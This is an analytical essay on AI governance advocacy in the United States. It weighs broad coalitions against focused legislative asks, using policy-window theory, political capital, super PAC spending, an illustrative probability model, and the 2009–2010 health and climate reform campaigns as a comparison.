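# Broad Coalitions and Focused Asks in AI Governance Advocacy

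## Policy windows, political capital and the two strategies

AI governance advocates try to persuade governments to regulate how companies develop and use artificial intelligence. Most of the groups doing this work in the United States are small, and a small group can press lawmakers hard on only one or two things at a time, so it has to choose between joining a broad coalition and making a focused ask. The members of a broad coalition have different main concerns (jobs, children, privacy, the powers of the states) but campaign together and defend one another's priorities. A focused ask is a demand for one specific measure, such as export controls on AI chips, that the group doesn't tie to anything its allies want.

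Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment who writes on AI politics, described the choice facing American AI safety groups in July 2026. They had allied themselves with child safety groups, unions and populists of the left and right. The alliance was very good at stopping bills, but Leicht argued in *The Flood* that most of its members would never accept a deal that gave up state AI laws in return for narrow safety rules. A safety group would have had to break with its allies to get such a deal.

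Both strategies draw on the same limited money, contacts and trust. Both also depend on timing, because a legislature only occasionally takes up any one subject seriously.

### Policy windows

The standard account of that timing comes from John Kingdon, a political scientist who studied how health and transport issues reached the federal government's agenda. His 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* separates policymaking into three "streams". *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) explains that these can run in any order and at different speeds. In the older account, policymaking followed a fixed sequence in which officials noticed a problem, experts worked out the options, and politicians picked the best one.

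The problem stream consists of conditions that officials have come to believe government should fix. The policy stream consists of proposals that researchers, congressional staff and interest groups suggest, criticise and rework, often for years. The proposals that survive tend to be workable, affordable and tolerable to elected politicians. The politics stream includes elections, changes of personnel, the national mood and pressure from organised groups. A policy window is a short period when a problem, a ready proposal and political willingness coincide, so that a law can pass.

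Attention can shift to a new problem overnight, but a serious proposal takes years to develop. A group that starts drafting when a crisis arrives will usually finish after attention has shifted again. Kingdon's advocates therefore "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". He called the people who do this well policy entrepreneurs. They put their own time, energy and reputation into an idea, and when a window opens, they connect it to a current problem and find the votes for it.

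Manulak, who applied Kingdon's framework to Canada's decisions on the Kosovo crisis, points out that specialists in the policy stream reach agreement by persuasion, whereas people in the politics stream bargain. They build coalitions by offering concessions and benefits to whoever joins. For an AI safety group, the concession is usually support for an ally's demand, and the two strategies differ over whether the ally's backing is worth that concession.

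There is some historical evidence that early preparation helps. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, an essay by gabsherm, gives three examples. The 2008 bank rescue grew out of a plan that the Treasury had drafted months before the crash. The 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks borrowed heavily from recommendations that a federal commission had published nine months before the SolarWinds hack was discovered. The PATRIOT Act, passed within weeks of the September 11, 2001 attacks, drew on existing surveillance proposals that had lacked political support. As gabsherm concedes, though, the winning text in all three cases came from people inside government or close to it. The examples show that having a text ready helps, but they provide much less evidence about whether an outside group can get its own text chosen.

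A policy window often opens after a focusing event, a sudden and rare event that draws intense attention because of its size or the harm it reveals. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), Birkland examined natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most of them changed which issues dominated their field. They could also stir interest groups into action, some trying to widen the issue and others to contain it. In *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (2026), Signé reviews this research and lists what determines whether a disaster opens a window: whether the public already cared about the subject, whether the causes and harms are clear, and whether organised groups are ready to mobilise.

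Even then the time is short. After some mass shootings, American support for stricter gun laws has jumped by as much as 20%, according to the textbook chapter *Policy Streams and "Windows" of Opportunity*, but public interest has generally faded within a month, which is less time than most bills need to get through Congress.

The Commons Library's *Resources assessing and opening policy windows* summarises several reasons from Kingdon's later work that windows close. The crisis may pass, a key official may leave, or people may decide that the effort is going nowhere. A window can also close because the problem appears to have gone away, so a weak law can close it as firmly as a strong one. Finally, a window can close because no single alternative emerges, which is a risk for any alliance with a long list of demands.

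Later scholars split the policy window in two. In the version Signé describes, a problem becomes a proposal during an agenda window, and a separate decision window determines whether the proposal becomes law. Party numbers and veto powers matter far more in the decision window. In the United States, AI has reached the policy agenda more easily than it has produced decisions. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 brought a rush of political attention, but two years later Leicht, in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024), judged that the window had been too small for safety groups' ambitions. In 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash* still described federal regulation of AI as near zero.

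Some windows follow the calendar, so advocates can prepare for them. In January 2026 Leicht, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, predicted that Congress would do little before the November elections. He expected a window to open when the new Congress sat in January 2027 and to close when the presidential primary campaigns began late that year. He reasoned that politicians who want to campaign on an issue have little interest in settling it first. He repeated the forecast in August, in ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*. If he is right, American groups will have less than a year to use whatever influence they have.

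### Political capital

People in politics call that influence political capital, meaning the limited access, trust, money, staff time and favours that a group can use to get a decision. The AI safety movement has little of it. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), an essay by the head of the think tank CeSIA, estimates that the AI safety governance field has roughly 45 organisations and 500 people, of whom only about a fifth do advocacy. It counts 40 members of Congress who have spoken publicly about human-level AI or loss of control, and about three who would push for safety even to their own disadvantage. By comparison, gabsherm reports that more than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists work on AI.

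Advocacy groups use up some kinds of capital, including money, staff time, favours and goodwill. In the 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, two rival political funds fought over Alex Bores, a state legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law. Leicht estimates that $19 million went towards supporting Bores, who lost. Staff time is also limited, so a congressional aide who gives an hour to a briefing on data centres cannot use that hour for chips. A lawmaker who takes on the AI companies as a favour to a group loses some standing, and will not do it every month. Goodwill is easy to waste, and Leicht thought that the opponents of state AI laws lost some each time they tried to rush their measure through Congress at the last minute.

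Trust and reputation can grow with use. An aide who got a straight answer last time is more likely to call again. Sneha Revanur, who founded the advocacy group Encode and has campaigned for two state AI laws that passed, argues in *Sneha Revanur on how a small team of activists helped pass landmark state laws* that each win sets a higher standard for the next and adds to the movement's power. Persuasion also builds up through repetition. The CeSIA essay cites a study of doorstep canvassing in which a ten-minute conversation shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, a very small change. It infers that a single meeting with an official achieves almost nothing. Officials need to hear the same point several times, preferably from people who do not work together.

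It is hard to say how far political capital grows with use. Revanur's evidence is a series of victories and Leicht's example of lost goodwill is a series of defeats, so perhaps capital grows mainly for those who win. If using capital mostly depletes it, a group should save it for the measure it cares about most, but if using it mostly builds more, helping allies in their fights may leave the group stronger when it pursues its own measure.

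### The possible allies

Six kinds of group recur in American AI politics. AI safety organisations worry about catastrophes, such as AI-assisted weapons or systems that escape human control. They want frontier safety rules, which would place legal duties on the developers of the most capable models, such as publishing safety plans, reporting incidents and undergoing outside audits. Child safety groups want protection from harmful chatbots and often want companies to check users' ages. One campaigner in Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* calls age checks the linchpin of most regulation concerning children. Unions want to protect jobs and working conditions. Civil liberties groups care about surveillance, discrimination and free expression, and some of them oppose age checks as a threat to privacy. China hawks, found in both parties and in the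 security think tanks, want to stop China from getting advanced chips. Industry is divided on many things, but a large part of it wants one light national standard instead of many state laws.

People concerned about AI's present-day harms and people worried about extinction do not always like each other. Lawfare's *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* describes some in the first group who dismiss talk of extinction as hype, and some in the second who regard present-day harms as trivial by comparison.

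Alliances differ in membership breadth, which is how varied the groups are, and in agenda breadth, which is how many different demands they make. The two often rise together because each new kind of member tends to bring its own demand. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht doubts that arguments about loss of control could sustain a mass movement by themselves, and expects its organisers to draw on fears about jobs, inequality and the environment.

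But the two can also come apart, and all four combinations exist:

- **Varied members, many demands.** The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 united more than 40 organisations from labour, religious, media and libertarian circles behind five headline demands, from safety tests to workers' rights, according to the certification company AI CERTs.
- **Varied members, one demand.** In 2025 child safety groups, unions and populists joined the safety groups to oppose a proposed ban on state AI laws. They needed to agree on nothing else.
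- **Similar members, one demand.** PauseAI, a protest group whose supporters mostly share a fear of catastrophe, campaigns for a halt to the training of more powerful systems.
- **Similar members, many demands.** The "tech right", a set of technology investors and founders close to the Trump administration, has pursued wins on cryptocurrency, AI rules and export controls, usually where few voters were watching, as Leicht recounts in *The Devil You Know*.

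A coalition can even end up with no specific agenda. The CeSIA essay describes a joint submission to an international consultation by about ten civil society organisations. The organisations feared that officials would throw away a letter that named a risk they did not believe in, so the final text named no specific risk. CeSIA declined to sign and sent its own submission.

### Blocking and enacting in Congress

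Whether an alliance needs a shared agenda depends on whether it is trying to block a proposal or get a new law enacted. American institutions make blocking much easier than enacting.

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law preempts, or overrides, state laws that conflict with it, and Congress can also preempt state laws on a whole subject. A federal law can set a floor that states may exceed, as many do with the minimum wage, or a ceiling that forbids stricter state rules, as with fuel-economy standards for cars. The difference matters in AI policy because states have done most of the legislating. The Council on Foreign Relations counted over 1,200 AI-related bills introduced by state lawmakers in 2025 alone, and California and New York both adopted frontier safety rules that year. A federal floor would leave those rules in place, while a ceiling could override them along with state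 laws on children, jobs and privacy.

The second rule is that the Senate needs the votes of 60 of its 100 members to end debate on most bills. A bill must pass both the House of Representatives and the Senate, and then needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Because a minority of senators can keep debate open, in practice 41 of them can stop most bills. Certain budget measures can pass with a simple majority under a special procedure. Neither party has held 60 seats since early 2010, so nearly every ordinary law needs votes from both. Leicht, looking ahead to 2027, assumed that an AI bill would need 60 votes.

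Because so few bills become law, advocates look for a must-pass bill, one that Congress is expected to pass every year or by a deadline. The usual example is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets defence policy each year. Bills that keep the government funded are another. Members attach unrelated measures to these bills, and colleagues who dislike an addition may still vote for the whole. Cairney and Zahariadis note that this feature of American lawmaking lets advocates get their favoured solutions adopted when some other bill is moving. It works less well for controversial measures, because party leaders do not want to endanger the defence bill for one member's project, and a single influential legislator can often have an addition removed.

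A blocking alliance needs to win at only one of these stages, and its members can object for different reasons. That is why such different groups joined the fight over state AI laws. Leicht observed in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* that a ten-year moratorium was easy for child safety groups and unions to oppose because it "preempts everyone's favorite idea". He expected that uniting the same groups behind specific proposals would be much harder. To enact a law, they would have to agree on a text, stay united through every stage, and decide whose demand to drop when they were short of votes.

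## The arguments for broad coalitions and for focused asks

Supporters of broad coalitions think the extra votes are worth a concession to allies. Leicht, whose essays make up much of the case against such coalitions, thinks a small partner will usually end up with a law that addresses another member's problem.

### What allies can offer

AI safety groups have few voters of their own. Rogelberg reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026) that when Blue Rose Research surveyed more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, AI ranked only 29th in importance, though it had risen more than any other issue. Leicht wrote in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This* (February 2025) that people approve of safety rules when a pollster asks, but don't mention the subject when they list their own priorities. Child safety groups start from a much stronger position. Transformer cites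 a poll in which 90% of Americans wanted Congress to put protecting children from AI ahead of growth in the tech sector.

Different allies also reach different politicians. Most politicians friendly to unions are Democrats, most of those friendly to right-wing populists are Republicans, and an ordinary Senate bill needs votes from both parties. Leicht rejects the argument for one big coalition but states it fairly. Its supporters believe that Democrats will lead on regulating technology, and that no Democrat can build a majority against labour, child safety groups, industry and public opinion all at once.

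The weakness of a broad coalition is that the votes its allies bring in depend on the allies' concerns. A senator who backs a bill because parents want it has no particular reason to insist on the section about frontier models, so a bill can have 60 votes while only a handful of senators care whether that section stays in.

Allies might also protect a small group from industry money. Much of that money goes through super PACs, American political committees that may spend unlimited sums for or against candidates if they do not coordinate with a campaign. Two networks of super PACs oppose each other over AI. One of them, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with around $100 million. It wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Its biggest donors include the investors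 Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The network says it favours regulation as long as Congress takes the lead (Fortune, 2026).

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, founded the rival network, Public First, a few months later to push for stricter safeguards. The AI developer Anthropic has given it $20 million, according to Gizmodo. Sledge (2026) adds in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million himself, and that the company's donations to a nonprofit linked with the network came with a ban on using them for elections.

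In October 2025 Leicht described how Leading the Future could get results without running many advertisements. Its staff would call congressional offices, mention the $100 million, and list the organisations that the office should avoid. They would also bring up Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections and served as the model for the AI networks. Fairshake frightened politicians easily because hardly any voters cared about cryptocurrency, so politicians could give way without losing votes. An office could drop an AI safety group just as easily, but it would find it harder to stop meeting child safety groups or unions. An AI safety group that works with them might share their protection.

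Leicht accepts that public attention makes this kind of money less effective, but he doubts that it protects a safety group's own demands. Industry lobbyists may be unable to defeat a popular bill but still get one obscure clause removed. Worse for the safety groups, he argues, their allies might notice that the lobbyists stay away whenever the safety groups are absent, and stop inviting those groups.

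The 2026 midterm elections support the first half of his argument. Sledge calculated in late October that AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races, and observers told him the industry had realised how unpopular it was. Leading the Future's largest expenditure on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". But most of the Republicans whom Public First backed in close races also lost, so the party's poor showing probably explains more of these losses than AI does. The results are also not evidence of whether a lobbyist could get a clause struck out in a private negotiation.

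Another argument for coalitions is that some policies serve several causes at once. Danny Weiss, chief advocacy officer of the children's group Common Sense Media, compares an AI product for children to a car seat, which has to pass a safety test before it goes on sale. He told Transformer that if governments applied this kind of testing broadly, it could help with AI-assisted weapons and loss of control. Sonia Livingstone, who studies child safety at the London School of Economics, prefers rules about how companies design their products to rules about particular harms, because design rules can also cover risks nobody has thought of yet. An AI safety group that supported either idea would advance its own goals while helping an ally.

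The difficulty came up with California's AB 1064, which Weiss's organisation had lobbied for. The original bill would have required AI developers to put their models through a safety audit, the provision with the most to offer a safety group. Only a weaker version without the audit reached Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed it in October 2025 because he thought it might amount to a total ban on children using the products. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, would prefer federal rules on transparency and auditing that cover child safety as one risk among several. He worries that separate laws for separate harms will pull developers in different directions.

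Leicht has argued both sides. In October 2025 he wrote that most laws prompted by public anger about children or jobs would do nothing to reduce frontier risk, partly because the obvious measures that serve both causes were already in place. The federal government had a testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and states had basic transparency rules. But that same autumn, in *AI & Child Safety*, he urged legislators to use the policy window opened by alarm over teenage suicides to pass general rules on how persuasive AI systems treat their users, rather than age checks, which children get around. Those rules would deal with manipulation, however, and he recommended them mainly for near-term harms.

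Groups that have campaigned together can also start the next campaign sooner. After the defeat of SB 1047, California's frontier safety bill of 2024, Leicht expected its critics to be more effective next time because they knew each other and had already tested their arguments. The same should hold for the bill's supporters. But allies who trust a group because it has never bargained with industry will stop trusting it when it does. Leicht concedes that safety groups would damage their standing within their coalition if they opened talks on a deal and the talks failed. He suggested that less committed organisations begin the talks privately, while those bound to the coalition voice mild reservations in public and let congressional offices know that they will not fight a deal. Allies who found out would probably stop trusting the groups involved.

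In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, observed that safety advocates raise large sums, seek influence inside governments and companies, and favour people who share their worries for jobs and grants. Outsiders see a small group gathering power and push back, whatever its motives. He advised advocates to give more weight to legitimacy, for instance by informing the public. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* similarly complains that by working behind the scenes, the safety community left a vacuum that industry lobbyists and populists have filled. Both are good arguments for working in the open but weaker ones for taking on allies' demands, since a group can campaign openly for a single measure.

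### Shared policies and shared words

Coalition members can support the same policy for different reasons. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) addresses researchers divided over whether to focus on AI's present harms or its long-term dangers. It borrows a term from constitutional law, the "incompletely theorised agreement", in which people agree on a practical measure without resolving their deeper disagreement, as happened with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The paper recommends this approach when the disagreement is unlikely to end soon and the practical problem is urgent.

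Stix and Maas give several examples of AI policies that people could support for different reasons. Researchers could adopt more cautious norms for publishing work that criminals might misuse. Some would support these norms to protect vulnerable people from abuse, and others because they fear the open development of very advanced systems. Limits on AI systems that steer people's beliefs would appeal to critics of commercial surveillance and to people who worry that one generation might use AI to lock in its values for all later generations. Stix and Maas expect policymakers to take a single, integrated proposal more seriously than several competing ones.

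Stix and Maas draw their evidence from earlier technologies. In the 1950s and 1960s, natural and social scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems kept to a few concrete policy goals and persuaded important officials, which prepared the way for the 1972 treaty limiting those systems. Nanotechnology researchers had a bitter public quarrel in 2003 and, Stix and Maas suggest, missed a chance to shape policy. But these were mostly experts advising governments, and none of them had to decide whose section to delete from a bill. Stix and Maas also say they are assuming that a community has more influence when it presents a united front.

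Stix and Maas acknowledge that coalition members who skip the discussion of reasons may not know which future question will split them. An early agreement can also cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. They think the worst outcome is an agreement on something as vague as "responsible AI", which commits nobody to anything and still makes it harder for members to discuss their disagreement. They advise groups to stay close to concrete measures, such as a certification scheme with named tests.

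Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, uses the term "conflationary alliance" for a group that owes its size to members using the same word for different things. Such alliances resist attempts to define the word, because a definition would break them up. In *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (2023), he recalled about thirty long conversations in which he had asked people what they meant by "consciousness". He lists seventeen different answers, including introspection, feeling pleasure and pain, being awake, and a sense of where one's body is. Nearly all of the people thought consciousness valuable, but more than 80% seemed surprised to hear what others had said it meant.

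He mentions "safety" and "alignment" as other possible cases but does not argue for them. Readers criticised his method, which was informal and relied on memory. Still, the idea fits AI politics well enough to be useful. A parents' group may call a chatbot safe if it does not harm teenagers, while a safety researcher may mean that it cannot help anyone to make a pathogen. Both can sign a statement in favour of safe AI. Unlike the members of the coalition that Stix and Maas propose, who agree on a text knowing that their reasons differ, members of a conflationary alliance have agreed only on a word, and may not discover their disagreement until a legislative drafter asks for a definition.

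### The trouble with being a minor partner

Leicht doubts that a blocking coalition can agree on a bill, because a union worried about layoffs has no good reason to support a measure on frontier risk when it could have one that deals only with layoffs. Supporters of coalitions can answer that the union could back the frontier clause in exchange for the safety group's support on the labour clause. Legislators make such bargains all the time.

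According to Leicht, the bargain fails in the final days of negotiation. When the bill is close to passing, industry may offer to drop its opposition if one clause is removed, or a single lawmaker who dislikes that clause may threaten to walk away. The other coalition members must then either risk their own law or give up the clause. Leicht sees few reasons to think they would take that risk for a partner with little leverage, so he expects the frontier safety clause to be among the first things cut.

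One answer is that the partners expect to need each other again, and that safety groups have money. Leicht granted in October 2025 that these groups were capable and well funded, but thought this would count for less as larger organisations moved into AI policy. By July 2026 he was predicting a large influx of money, as employees of AI developers grew rich from their companies' stock market listings and looked for ways to spend on safety. If he is right, safety groups will be less junior than he first expected. But money does not give a group its own voters, so allies could still take the donations and drop the clause.

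His essay *Seductive Salience* (April 2026), subtitled "AI politics will be about politics, not AI", makes a less intuitive argument about public attention. It separates the narrow debate between safety groups and accelerationists, who want fast development with few rules, from the much larger public argument about how AI affects jobs, children and daily life. Safety groups have been gaining in the narrow debate because AI is unpopular. But as the larger argument grows, the narrow one matters less, and both camps become minor members of alliances that other people run. Safety groups that measure themselves only against the accelerationists will therefore overrate their prospects.

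Weiss sees more benefit in the attention. He told Transformer that concern for children made safety a topic of conversation about AI, when otherwise people talked only of winning a race against China. Leicht wrote in *The Flood* that AI safety would become a mainstream concern "in some shape or form". That fits poorly with his prediction that safety groups will shrink into irrelevance, unless the mainstream concern turns out to be about something else, as Critch's idea suggests it could. It is also unclear how far attention leads to action. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* describes tests of competing political messages about AI and the economy in several countries. The messages moved people's policy preferences in the expected direction but made them less willing to take part in political campaigns.

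Leicht also complains that concessions to allies make safety policy look partisan. His European example is the EU's AI Act. Safety advocates mainly wanted its rules for general-purpose models, but right-wing parties and industry disliked the Act's many concessions to civil society groups. When the whole bill was in danger at the last minute, the advocates ended up on the same side as everyone else who wanted to save it. In California, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047, which made it easy to portray the bill's supporters as protecting their own jobs.

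By February 2025 he thought that Republicans saw American safety policy as Democratic and attacked it, while Democrats did not care enough about it to put it in their platform. He warned safety groups against "poisoned wins", such as joining environmentalists against data centres. He expected opponents to blame the safety movement for every unpopular provision in the resulting laws, and he advised saving political capital for something more important.

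Allies do not explain all of this, because Republicans also associated safety policy with the Biden administration, and a narrow bill from the same advocates would have had the same problem. Leicht reports that many critics of SB 1047 kept opposing it after its supporters had made substantial concessions, so a shorter list of demands does not necessarily reduce opposition. His preferred bargaining partner, the "tech right", is also associated with a party. He predicted that it could become a burden for Republicans in the 2028 election, with Democrats accusing them of selling out workers to tech billionaires. A safety group that had just made a deal with those billionaires would have to defend it.

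That deal was his alternative to the coalition. In October 2025, he built on a proposal by the policy writer Dean Ball and suggested that Congress enact federal frontier safety rules and, in return, preempt some state AI laws. The safety rules would be narrow but stronger than California's existing transparency law. He thought safety groups would not risk their alliances without at least light testing of models before release or some basic regulation of the developers as companies. The preemption would also cover subjects beyond frontier safety where a patchwork of state laws seemed especially burdensome. Safety groups would also have to promise not to add their allies' demands to the bill.

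Leicht wanted this settled before the midterms because he expected both sides to lose influence afterwards. The organisations that lead the safety coalition expect new state laws and growing public concern to bring them better terms if they wait. In the summer of 2026 they rejected the Great American AI Act, a federal draft that contained a trade of this kind.

A focused ask might also pass without much public bargaining. Leicht refers to "Secret Congress", legislation that both parties pass quietly because few voters are watching. This works for measures that impose little financial or political burden. If a measure would burden someone heavily, one party can gain by publicizing it, and in early 2025 Leicht thought many safety demands were too burdensome to escape notice.

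### A worked comparison

Some invented numbers help show what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a safety group can work on either a coalition bill, which has a 0.30 probability of passing, or a focused bill, which has a 0.15 probability. If the coalition bill passes, the probability that it still contains the group's clause is 0.4. The group's chance of getting its clause through the coalition is therefore 0.30 × 0.4 = 0.12, so the focused bill is the better choice at 0.15, even though it is half as likely to pass.

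Let *c* be the coalition bill's chance of passing, *s* the clause's chance of surviving if it does, and *f* the focused bill's chance of passing. The coalition is better when *c* × *s* is greater than *f*, or equivalently when *s* is greater than *f*/*c*. Here *f*/*c* is 0.15/0.30, so the two strategies tie at a survival rate of 0.5. At 0.6, the coalition gives the clause a 0.18 chance of passing, compared with 0.15 for the focused bill. Two advocates could therefore agree on both bills' chances of passing and still choose opposite strategies, because one thinks allies would defend the clause four times in ten and the other thinks six.

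Adding members does not always help. A new ally might raise *c* from 0.30 to 0.36, but if it also brings a demand that competes with the group's clause and lowers *s* from 0.4 to 0.3, the group's chance falls from 0.12 to 0.108. Leicht's account of the final days also suggests that *c* and *s* may be linked. If negotiators cut the clause to win the last few votes, *c* is high partly because *s* is low, and the group cannot raise one without lowering the other.

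Blocking a bill is different because the group has no clause that could be cut. If the coalition defeats the bill, every member gets what it wanted, so *s* is close to 1 and the group can base its decision almost entirely on *c*. For example, if a coalition has a 0.7 probability of stopping a bill and the group alone has 0.4, a survival rate of 0.95 gives the group a 0.665 chance of success in the coalition, which is still better than acting alone. The rate is a little below 1 because the bill's sponsors can win over one ally with a concession, such as exempting child safety laws from a ban on state legislation, and keep pushing the bill over the others' opposition.

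In the example so far, the two laws have been equally valuable. In the table below, a full frontier safety law is worth 10 units to the group, and each entry is the average number of units a strategy brings the group. These numbers are also invented.

| Assumption | Coalition bill | Focused bill | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 0.30 × 0.4 × 10 = 1.2 | 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 | Focused |
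| Clause survives with probability 0.6, but negotiators weaken it to 6 units | 0.30 × 0.6 × 6 = 1.08 | 1.5 | Focused |
| The focused bill also preempts state laws worth 4 units | 1.2 | 0.15 × (10 − 4) = 0.9 | Coalition |
| The rest of the coalition bill is worth 2 units to the group | 0.30 × (0.4 × 10 + 2) = 1.8 | 1.5 | Coalition |
| Leaving the coalition lowers the chance of winning a later 10-unit fight by 0.05 | 1.2 | 1.5 − 0.05 × 10 = 1.0 | Coalition |

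The fourth row is the argument from shared policy tools, in which an audit system built for child safety has some value to the group even if the group's own clause is left out. The last row matters because the group loses its allies whether or not the focused bill passes. With the starting numbers, the focused bill is ahead by only 0.3 units, and a drop of three percentage points in the chance of winning a later fight of equal value cancels that lead. If Leicht is right about partisanship, though, joining the coalition could easily lower the group's chances in a later fight by the same amount, because the group would become known as one party's ally. Neither Leicht nor the people he disagrees with have estimated these effects.

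### One coalition or several independent groups

A movement with enough money does not have to choose one approach. Leicht argued for more varied safety organisations as early as February 2025, and *The Flood* makes the case at length. He wanted several independent groups, each with its own donors, staff and political style, because a small cluster of like-minded organisations dominated safety advocacy in Washington at the time.

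Part of his reasoning is that different politicians tend to listen to different advocates. A Republican outsider might listen to a donor who cares about AI safety, but not to one with roots in the Democratic establishment. A moderate who likes technology might accept a narrow frontier safety law while avoiding the usual pro-regulation groups, and a left-wing populist would want nothing to do with organisations tied to AI companies. For a bill to win 60 Senate votes, all three kinds of politician have to be able to explain it to their supporters. He also thinks nobody yet knows which safety policy is best, so a movement united behind one agenda could succeed in Congress and still fail to make AI safer.

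Finally, he argues that if a few organisations represent all of AI safety, opponents can attack them as a bloc, raise money against them and spend in the same races. A wide range of groups would be harder to target. He admits that these groups would sometimes fight each other, and that the experienced political staff they need would not take orders on tactics.

The reply is that one PAC with one strategy can find where pressure will work best and put all its resources there, whereas several small groups may each be too weak to matter. Leicht takes this seriously but thinks political money has two main thresholds. The first is enough to find a message that suits a politician and convince them it is worth standing by, which a moderately funded group can do. The second is enough to get the politician elected, which is so hard that additional millions may achieve very little. He thinks the movement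 should reach the first threshold in as many places as possible.

With the invented numbers, if separate organisations pursued the coalition bill and the focused bill, and the two outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − (0.88 × 0.85), or about 0.25, well above the chance for either bill alone. If dividing the money and staff halved each bill's chance, the figure would drop to about 0.13, which is worse than putting everything into the focused bill. To match that strategy, each effort would have to keep about 58% of its original chance. Leicht believes that extra money quickly loses its effect, which implies that they would keep more than that. Open conflict would lower the combined chance, and a coalition that campaigned against the focused bill could bring that bill's chance close to zero.

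Leicht's main example is Bores's defeat in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, on June 23, 2026. Bores, who co-authored the state's RAISE Act on frontier AI safety, finished second with 35% of the vote to Micah Lasher's 39% (City & State, 2026).

News reports consistently put Leading the Future's spending against Bores at a little over $8 million, but their figures for spending in support of him vary with what they count. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* put Public First's spending at roughly $13 million, and Stan later put it at about $15 million. Rogelberg's total of $19 million, which Leicht uses, covers pro-safety super PACs in general. Only one House primary has ever cost more than this one, according to AdImpact data in the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler*.

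Leicht thinks this shows that a big, visible effort provokes opponents who can derail it for much less money. He adds that such battles scare other politicians away from AI, and that congressional leaders have been encouraging members not to take a position on it. But Lasher was the favourite from the start, as Leicht acknowledges. Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, had chosen Lasher as his successor, and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, had provided $10 million in support. Bores might have lost by four points or more even if neither AI network had spent anything.

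The safety side lost the race to a candidate who had also campaigned on AI safety. After winning, Lasher promised to pursue much the same regulation as Bores and to take no cues from either company. Adam Kovacevich, who founded the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that the super PACs were partly sending signals to other politicians. Leading the Future wanted to show that anyone who writes AI rules without the industry becomes a target, and Public First wanted to show that it would support anyone who did. Leicht reports that people who work on campaigns defend the safety side's spending on those grounds, since staying out would have let Leading the Future acquire Fairshake's reputation for ending careers. Leading the Future's later retreat to safe seats gives their argument some support. Sledge suggests that the New York race may have forced the industry to keep a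 lower profile, though he also points to public anger over data centres and jobs.

Having more safety organisations probably would not have spared Bores, either. Leading the Future opposed him because of his record on AI legislation, which did not depend on how many groups supported him. More than one pro-safety super PAC was already involved, and they all backed the same candidate. Leicht's plan depends on organisations whose politics differ enough for them to choose different candidates, and by his own account Washington had very few of those at the time.

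## Health reform and climate legislation in the United States, 2009–2010

In 2009, campaigners for wider health insurance and for limits on greenhouse gases tried to use the same policy window. Barack Obama had just become president, Democrats controlled both houses of Congress, and his first budget message listed both causes among his main priorities. Health reform became law in March 2010. The climate bill passed the House of Representatives, but the Senate never voted on it.

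The Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol (2013), in *Naming the Problem*, traced much of the difference in outcome to how the two campaigns had organised. The climate campaign relied on a private bargain with large companies. Health reformers bargained with industry too, but they also had a national alliance that could pressure members of Congress in their own districts. Her analysis annoyed many environmentalists, and some of their objections are strong.

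### The climate campaign

Under cap and trade, the government limits total emissions, lowers the limit over time, and issues allowances that companies can buy and sell. A company that can cut its pollution cheaply sells its spare allowances to one that can't. Congress had used this method against acid rain in 1990, with a Republican president's support, and emissions fell further and more cheaply than forecasters had expected. Several environmental groups wanted to use it for carbon dioxide.

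Their alliance with business, the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), went public in January 2007. Its members had only one demand, a climate law, and two years later they published a detailed plan for it. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a member, announced in *Business and Environmental Leaders Release Landmark Blueprint for Climate Protection Legislation* (2009) that 26 corporations and five environmental groups had worked out the plan together. Each member paid $100,000 a year and sent its chief executive to the talks.

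Skocpol thinks the environmental groups were bound to do badly in these talks. A company could negotiate good terms for itself inside USCAP while its trade association lobbied against the whole bill. The environmental groups had no such fallback, because campaigning publicly for tougher terms would have wrecked the deal. They therefore kept conceding on free allowances and on offsets, which let a polluter pay for reductions elsewhere. Leicht's proposed deal over state AI laws carries a similar risk, since an AI developer could accept safety rules in the talks and leave a super PAC to fight them.

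The groups accepted these terms because they needed Republican votes. Democrats from coal and oil states were going to vote no, and USCAP's environmental members assumed that big companies could win over Republicans. Skocpol said at a symposium that USCAP had concentrated on deals in Congress and neglected its political base (*The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation to fight global warming*, Harvard Magazine, 2013).

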